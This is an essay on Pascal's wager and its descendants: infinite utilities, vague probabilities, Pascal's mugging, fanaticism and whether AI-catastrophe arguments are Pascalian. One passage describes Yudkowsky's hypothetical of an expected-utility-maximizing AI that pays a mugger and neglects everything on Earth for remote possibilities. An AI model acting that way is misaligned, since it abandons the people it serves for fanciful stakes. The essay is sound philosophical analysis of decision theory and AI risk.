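George Schlesinger proposed an extra rule that when expected utilities are infinite, one should choose the act that makes the prize most probable. Under this rule, outright wagering beats the coin, and the coin beats the lottery. An example from Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, makes the rule attractive. Two heavens offer the same eternal happiness, but a person who chooses the first has a 0.000001 probability of getting it, while a person who chooses the second has a 0.999999 probability. Anyone who doesn't get it is annihilated. Multiplying either probability by ∞ gives the same expected utility, although the second heaven is obviously the better choice.

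Roy Sorensen objected that Schlesinger's rule is ad hoc. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Paul Bartha has since given it a firmer basis in a decision theory that compares ratios of utilities. Hájek finds the rule plausible but points out that Pascal never appeals to it, so the original argument is still invalid. The rule can also be very demanding. Golding's version applies "regardless of what other probabilities or finite values are at stake", so a devout person would have to give up their work and friends if this made salvation even one billionth more likely.

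Bradley Monton (2011) tried to answer the objection without a new rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that if the coin lands tails, the person no longer has any prospect of the infinite prize and is in the same position as before the toss. If it was rational to toss the coin then, it is rational to toss it again. With probability 1, the coin will eventually land heads and she will wager for God.

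Robertson (2012) replied that some mixed strategies don't end this way. Let her roll a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then one with 16, and so on, and wager for God only if she rolls a 1. The probability that she never does is:

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2

Easwaran and Monton (2012) answered that, if time is continuous, she could finish this infinite series in as short a time as she likes, and would then have reason to roll again. They proved that someone who uses mixed strategies at uncountably many moments, each with some chance of wagering for God, will wager for God at one of them with probability 1. They conceded that nobody could physically roll so many dice, but argued that she should do what an idealized version of herself would end up doing.

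All of this assumes that her expected utility becomes finite when the coin lands tails, which Hájek had already rejected in 2003. She might still come to wager for God in some other way, so by Pascal's arithmetic her expected utility is infinite whatever she does next, and she has no need to toss again. Real people also have much less time than Monton's idealized ones. Someone who buys one ticket a week in a million-ticket lottery for fifty years, and plans to wager for God if she wins, has about a 0.26% chance of ever wagering. By Pascal's calculation, her plan is as good as starting a religious life today.

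### Other values for salvation

The tie arises because half of ∞ is still ∞, so another solution is to give salvation a value that shrinks when multiplied by a half. Hájek worked out four ways to do this. One uses John Conway's surreal numbers, which include an infinite number ω (omega) that obeys ordinary arithmetic. Another gives each outcome an earthly and a heavenly value and compares the heavenly values first, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letters. One can also take the long-run average of happiness over time, in which a finite earthly life counts for nothing next to eternity. Finally, the prize can be a very large finite number, f. Leaving out the earthly payoffs, the results are:

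| Value of salvation | Wagering outright | Tossing a coin | What would be better than salvation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | Nothing |
| ω | pω | ½pω | ω + 1 |
| 1 unit of heavenly value | p | ½p | A third, still higher kind of value |
| A long-run average of 1 | p | ½p | A long-run average of 2 |
| f | pf | ½pf | f + 1 |

All four versions give valid arguments for wagering outright. The last column shows their drawbacks. Pascal wrote that "unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", and he promised that the winner gains everything. He therefore needs a value that doesn't grow when something is added to it but does shrink when it is halved, and Hájek sees no prospect of finding one. In 2018 Hájek offered a version that keeps ∞ for salvation and gives damnation −∞, but that conflicts with Pascal's remark about God's "less vast" justice to the outcast.

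How much this drawback matters depends on the purpose of the argument. Hájek and Jackson report Michael Rota's reply that human nature may prevent people from having anything better than salvation, even if something better is conceivable. Sylvia Wenmackers adds that a larger number on the utility scale need not correspond to any actual reward. Jackson and Rogers set Pascal's theology aside because they want to know whether people should care about infinite consequences. These are good replies for someone deciding how to live, since the fact that ω + 1 is larger than ω is no reason to turn down heaven. But they don't help Hacking, who claimed to have found a valid argument in Pascal's own text.

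### Infinite utility and the axioms

The usual justification for maximizing expected utility is that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will act as if they were doing so. One of these axioms, continuity, rules out infinite utilities. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C that they like exactly as much as B.

Let A be salvation, B one dollar and C nothing. Hájek and Jackson imagine a dial that sets the probability of salvation in the gamble. The gamble is better than a dollar at every positive setting, however low, and worth nothing at zero. No setting makes it worth exactly a dollar, so a person who values salvation at ∞ violates the axiom. Pascal's first premise, the table containing an infinite prize, therefore conflicts with the theory behind his rule for choosing.

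Surreal numbers almost supply the missing gamble, because a 1/ω chance of a prize worth ω is worth exactly 1. But the axiom requires an ordinary real probability, and 1/ω is infinitesimal. A large finite prize satisfies the axiom. A Pascalian who wants to keep the infinite prize can deny that rational preferences must be continuous, as Hájek argued in 1997. They then need another reason to maximize expected utility, because continuity is one of the axioms that supported it.

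### When the probability is a range

Few people could give an exact probability that God exists. Someone might say only that it lies between zero and one in ten. Hájek (2000) argued that the wager fails for anyone whose range includes zero. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, sets out the calculation. At every probability above zero, wagering for God is worth ∞ and wagering against is worth something finite. At zero, wagering for God is worth f₁, the value of a pious life in a godless world, and wagering against is worth f₃, the value of a worldly one. If f₁ is at least as great as f₃, wagering for God is never worth less than wagering against. If f₁ is smaller, wagering against is worth more at zero, so neither choice is best across the whole range.

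Treating the range as the set of admissible assignments gives the same result under Hacking's definition. If the two lives are equally good in a godless world, wagering for God has dominating expectation even when zero is admissible, because the two acts have equal expectation at zero and wagering for God has the higher expectation at every other probability. Pascal has to exclude zero only once he concedes to the libertine that the pious life is worse if there is no God.

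Susanna Rinard (2018) argued that if God's existence is contingent, a rational person's range can't include zero. Hájek and Jackson note that most philosophers of religion think it is not contingent, because God either exists necessarily or could not exist. They add that a range could start at an infinitesimal instead of zero, which would meet Rinard's requirement but bring back the problem with infinitesimals.

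Duncan, who is not a believer, objects that a range starting at zero is dogmatic. On the standard account of learning from evidence, a probability of zero can never rise. A person whose range starts at zero would still have a range starting at zero after hearing a booming voice from above and seeing a sea part, even with independent witnesses and cameras. They would also refuse to pay a penny for a ticket worth $100 million if God exists.

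Duncan argues that even if such a range is reasonable, a person can still choose by comparing how much expected utility they might lose with each act. They could miss out on an infinite amount by wagering against God, but only a finite amount by wagering for God. Under a more cautious rule, a person compares only the lowest expected utility that each act might have, which can favour the worldly life. Duncan replies that this much caution makes sense only when the worst case of the rejected act is intolerable, and that a religious life in a godless world is not usually that bad.

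## Pascal's mugging and small chances of AI catastrophe

Many objections to Pascal's third argument concern its infinite prize. In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom showed that a finite prize can cause similar problems.

### A mugger without a gun

In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its value. Pascal refuses, and puts the chance that the mugger keeps his word at one in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, but Pascal finds this promise much less credible because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

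The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes tonight. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days:

1,000 quadrillion × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 100 happy days

Pascal's expected gain is 99 days, after subtracting the one day that the wallet is worth. He values every extra day as much as the last and is not averse to risk, so he hands over the wallet.

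Pascal's mistake may have been to name a probability before hearing the promise. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) have him say instead that the chance of receiving x promised days is 1 in 1,000,000 × (x + 1,000), so that no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger answers that for a promise of x days, his boss will have 2ˣ other muggers silently promise the same, and the expected gain again grows without limit. Pascal can choose a probability that falls even faster, but he has to admit that he chose it only to keep his wallet.

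Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), two years before Bostrom's dialogue. His mugger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. For reasoners who follow a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable the longer the computer program needed to state it. Because such huge numbers take only a few symbols to write, a slightly longer program can describe vastly more victims, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

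Yudkowsky was concerned about artificial intelligence. A person would laugh at the mugger, but an AI built to maximize expected utility might pay and neglect everything on Earth for such remote possibilities.

### How the mugging differs from the wager

The wager's infinite prize is large enough to justify the bet at any positive probability. In the mugging, some finite prize is also large enough for any given probability, but it has to be larger when the probability is smaller. Someone who gives the mugger one chance in 10 quintillion of keeping his promise, a thousandth of the chance Pascal gives him, expects only a tenth of a day from it and should keep the wallet, so the mugger has to promise more.

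In Hacking's terms, paying the mugger cannot have dominating expectation, however large his finite promise, if every probability above zero is admissible. The mugger avoids this difficulty by asking a single person for their probability that he will deliver, so his promise only has to be large enough for that probability.

The objections to infinite utility don't apply to the mugging, because the prize is finite. With an infinite prize at stake, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is worth as much as wagering outright, but tossing a coin to decide whether to pay the mugger has an expected value of 49.5 days, half the 99 days from paying outright. The finite prize also satisfies the continuity axiom. Bostrom has Pascal mention his doubts about infinite values just before he gives in, and the mugger assures him that "my powers are strictly finite".

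### Fanaticism

The mugging is an instance of a more general view called fanaticism. It holds that any finite good you could have for sure is worse than a chance of some larger finite good, however small the chance, as long as it is above zero. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a donation certain to save 1,000 people from malaria. If fanaticism is true, a one in 10,000 chance of saving enough people is better, and a billion might be enough. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, also defines a negative version, which is closer to the debate about catastrophes. It holds that accepting any finite loss for certain is better than running a tiny risk of some large enough loss.

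One can arrive at fanaticism without calculating expected values. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1 per cent. Each trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, the holder has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

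Only three responses are possible. One can accept every trade in the series, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. One can be "timid" and refuse some trade, no matter how much it raises the payoff or how little it lowers the probability. Or one can deny that a series of improvements must end with something better than it started with.

### Ways to keep the wallet

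The simplest response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and Bradley Monton, who defends the idea, named it Nicolausian discounting after him. Nicholas Smith (2014) proposed that every decision has some probability threshold below which one may ignore an outcome. But Wilkinson (2020) points out in *In defense of fanaticism* that, on the reading Smith prefers, the threshold in a gamble with finitely many outcomes is lower than the probability of the least likely one. On that reading, Smith's rule does not help Pascal, whose gamble has only two outcomes.

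A fixed threshold stops the mugger, but it makes what the rule recommends depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. For example, an even chance of ten happy years is well above any threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. Someone who ignored them all would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. They think the repaired rule is still implausibly timid.

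Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that people who discount small probabilities are open to money pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a woman ignores any chance below one in a million. She owns a lottery ticket with a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a second round, where it would have a one in 2,000 chance of winning $1 billion. Her overall chance is one in two million, so she treats the ticket as worthless and pays $1 to swap it for one that pays $10,000 if it reaches the second round. If the new ticket fails in the first round, she has lost $1. If it reaches the second, her old ticket's chance of winning the billion is now one in 2,000, which she doesn't ignore, so she pays another $1 to swap back and ends up with her original ticket and $2 less.

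She could avoid this particular loss by looking ahead and refusing the first swap. Money pumps also don't clearly favour fanaticism, because Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists vulnerability to them among the arguments against it.

Another response is to put a limit on utility. If no reward can be worth more than a million happy days, Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion chance is worth at most a ten-billionth of a happy day. Beckstead and Thomas object that the value of helping people here would then depend on what happens in distant galaxies. If enough good things exist there, the universe is already close to the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly improve it. They find a limit on badness even less plausible, since another year of suffering seems to matter no less when many years of suffering came before it.

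They also argue against timidity with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. On a timid view, this raffle might be no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. If the raffle is changed to save 10,000 people in 99% of the winning cases and 999 in the other 1%, it is surely better. A further change to 100,000 and 998 improves it again. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. But on the timid view, that gamble was no better than the original raffle.

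### The opposite mugger

Hiller and Hasan would rather keep expected utility theory and correct the calculation. They argue that for every mugger who might reward Pascal for paying, there might be another who will reward him for refusing. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing attention to only one of these possibilities. They also argue that asking for the wallet is evidence against the mugger, since a being who could grant quadrillions of happy days would have little use for ten livres.

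This is the many-gods objection in a new setting, and Yudkowsky had already explained why it might fail here. Infinite prizes are all the same size and so seem to cancel, but finite ones cancel only if their probabilities match. In Bostrom's example, if the mugger who rewards payment is 1% more likely than the one who rewards refusal, the difference is worth one happy day, the same as the wallet. If the mugger promises a thousand times as much, a difference of a thousandth of 1% is enough.

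Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one group of remote possibilities than from the other. They concede that perhaps he should accept the offer if he did have a reason. Their reply doesn't justify ignoring small risks in general. Driving a car has a tiny chance of making climate change worse and an even smaller chance of making it better, so the two chances don't cancel out.

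Yudkowsky later considered a different correction, giving claims of enormous impact equally tiny probabilities. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he objected that someone who does this would apparently have to keep disbelieving the mugger even after seeing huge amounts of evidence for his powers.

### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. He begins with a choice between spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain and spending it on research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. Most people would save the person, but Wilkinson distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is one in 100 as when it is one in a million. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, accepts that people have such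 biases but still rejects fanaticism.

Wilkinson mainly argues that without fanaticism, the ranking of two options can depend on events that neither option affects, such as events in ancient Egypt. Russell shows that requiring the ranking to be independent of such events also causes problems. Suppose we flip a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if this takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than either. If distant events make no difference to the ranking, W here and W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

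But an extra coin can link X and Y so that one creates a single life while the other creates one fewer than twice W's number. Together they always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W. Russell concludes that either distant events can make a difference or something matters besides the number of lives. This weakens both the galaxy objection to limited utility and the argument for fanaticism.

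Fanaticism also leads back to Pascal's wager. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who accepts fanaticism must prefer even the tiniest chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite one. So someone who pays the mugger because the promised prize is finite can't use the infinite size of God's prize as a reason to reject the wager.

Rejecting fanaticism also creates problems. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that fully satisfying the intuitions against fanaticism requires giving up one of three very plausible principles. One is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true, and says, "All of the consistent views that emerge are very strange."

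### Whether AI risk is Pascalian

Derek Leben's 2020 *Philosophy Now* article, *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, compared AI to Pascal's wager. According to Hájek and Jackson, he argued that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits because there is a chance of an infinite loss. They mention similar arguments for banning DNA research, which might produce a strain of bacteria that wipes out humanity.

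Treating an AI catastrophe as an infinite loss raises the same problems as an infinite prize. A country that gives up AI still runs some risk of catastrophe, because other countries may build it. Its expected loss is therefore infinite whether or not it gives up AI, so the calculation gives it no reason to stop.

Most arguments about AI risk don't need an infinite loss, so the mugging is a closer comparison than the wager. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) wrote a sequel in which the mugger uses plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how little one person can affect it. According to Hiller and Hasan, Balfour concludes that under expected utility theory we should devote even our smallest decisions to humanity's long-term welfare, which might be a reason to abandon the theory.

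The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a reference page for the effective altruism movement, rejects the comparison for causes of this kind. It likens working on them to voting, which people do even though one vote is very unlikely to decide an election. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, similarly finds it hard to rule out such work without also ruling out voting, seatbelts and safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even at a probability of one in a quadrillion.

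A more direct reply is that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*Forbes Australia*, "Sock puppets", November 2026). The puzzles about tiny probabilities don't apply to a high risk, so someone who thinks Christiano is wrong should dispute his evidence.

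They may still bear on what one person should do about it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people is 10%, and one researcher's career would reduce it by one in a billion. The career would then save eight lives in expectation, although it would almost certainly make no difference. The one-in-a-billion figure alone is not enough reason to call this a mugging. If a million researchers each had the same effect and the effects added up, they would reduce the risk by one in 1,000. If each ignored her own contribution as too small to count, they would achieve none of that reduction.

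Some arguments do rely on probabilities as small as the mugger's. Russell discusses Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a million million million million is better than saving 100,000 lives. This estimate depends on the enormous number of people who could live if humanity settled the stars, whereas the eight lives in the researcher's case are all those of people alive today. The comparison with voting is also imperfect, because past elections help show how often one vote matters and in which direction it counts, but careers in AI safety have no such record.

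### Sorting the arguments with Hacking's division

Writers in this debate seldom discuss Hacking directly. Bostrom's dialogue and Yudkowsky's 2007 post do not mention him. Hiller and Hasan cite his 1972 article in a footnote to their opposite mugger, and Hájek and Jackson cite both the article and the 1975 book. His influence seems to run mainly through Hájek, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the wager and whom Wilkinson names as one of the few defenders of fanatical verdicts. Still, Hacking's three forms of the argument help to separate arguments about AI that people easily confuse, although neither he nor the other authors discussed here use them this way.

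"We lose nothing by being careful, so we may as well be" is an argument from dominance. It needs no probabilities, but it fails if caution would leave us worse off in the case where AI would have been safe anyway, as a pause that delays a useful medicine would. It also fails if a precaution could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent, for instance if careful developers pause and a careless one takes the lead. At best, the argument works for precautions that lose us nothing and can't backfire, and few people would object to those.

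The argument from equal chances assigns a probability of one half to catastrophe because nobody knows whether it will happen. Ignorance doesn't support that figure, just as it didn't for God's existence. Someone who treats accident, misuse, takeover and no catastrophe as four equally likely possibilities gets a 75% chance of catastrophe instead. But the argument doesn't need an even chance. If a precaution would certainly prevent a loss 100 times as large as its cost, any probability of that loss above 1% is enough to justify it. Christiano's claim has this form, but relies on a judgement about the evidence instead of an appeal to ignorance.

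"Any chance of extinction is enough" is an argument from dominating expectation. Taken literally, it works only if the loss is infinite, just as Pascal's argument works only if the prize is infinite. A modest version is more useful. If reasonable estimates of the risk run from 1% to 50%, and a precaution is worth taking even at 1%, people can agree to take it without agreeing on the risk.

This version still assumes that the precaution helps. Let a be the probability that it prevents a catastrophe, b the probability that it causes one, L the loss in a catastrophe and c the cost of the precaution. Its expected benefit is:

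(a − b) × L − c

If a is 3% and b is 1%, a large enough L makes the precaution worthwhile, but if the two percentages are swapped, a larger L makes it worse. When both pairs of estimates are reasonable, the precaution does not have dominating expectation, however terrible the catastrophe would be. People have to settle whether the precaution would help before the size of the loss can count in its favour.
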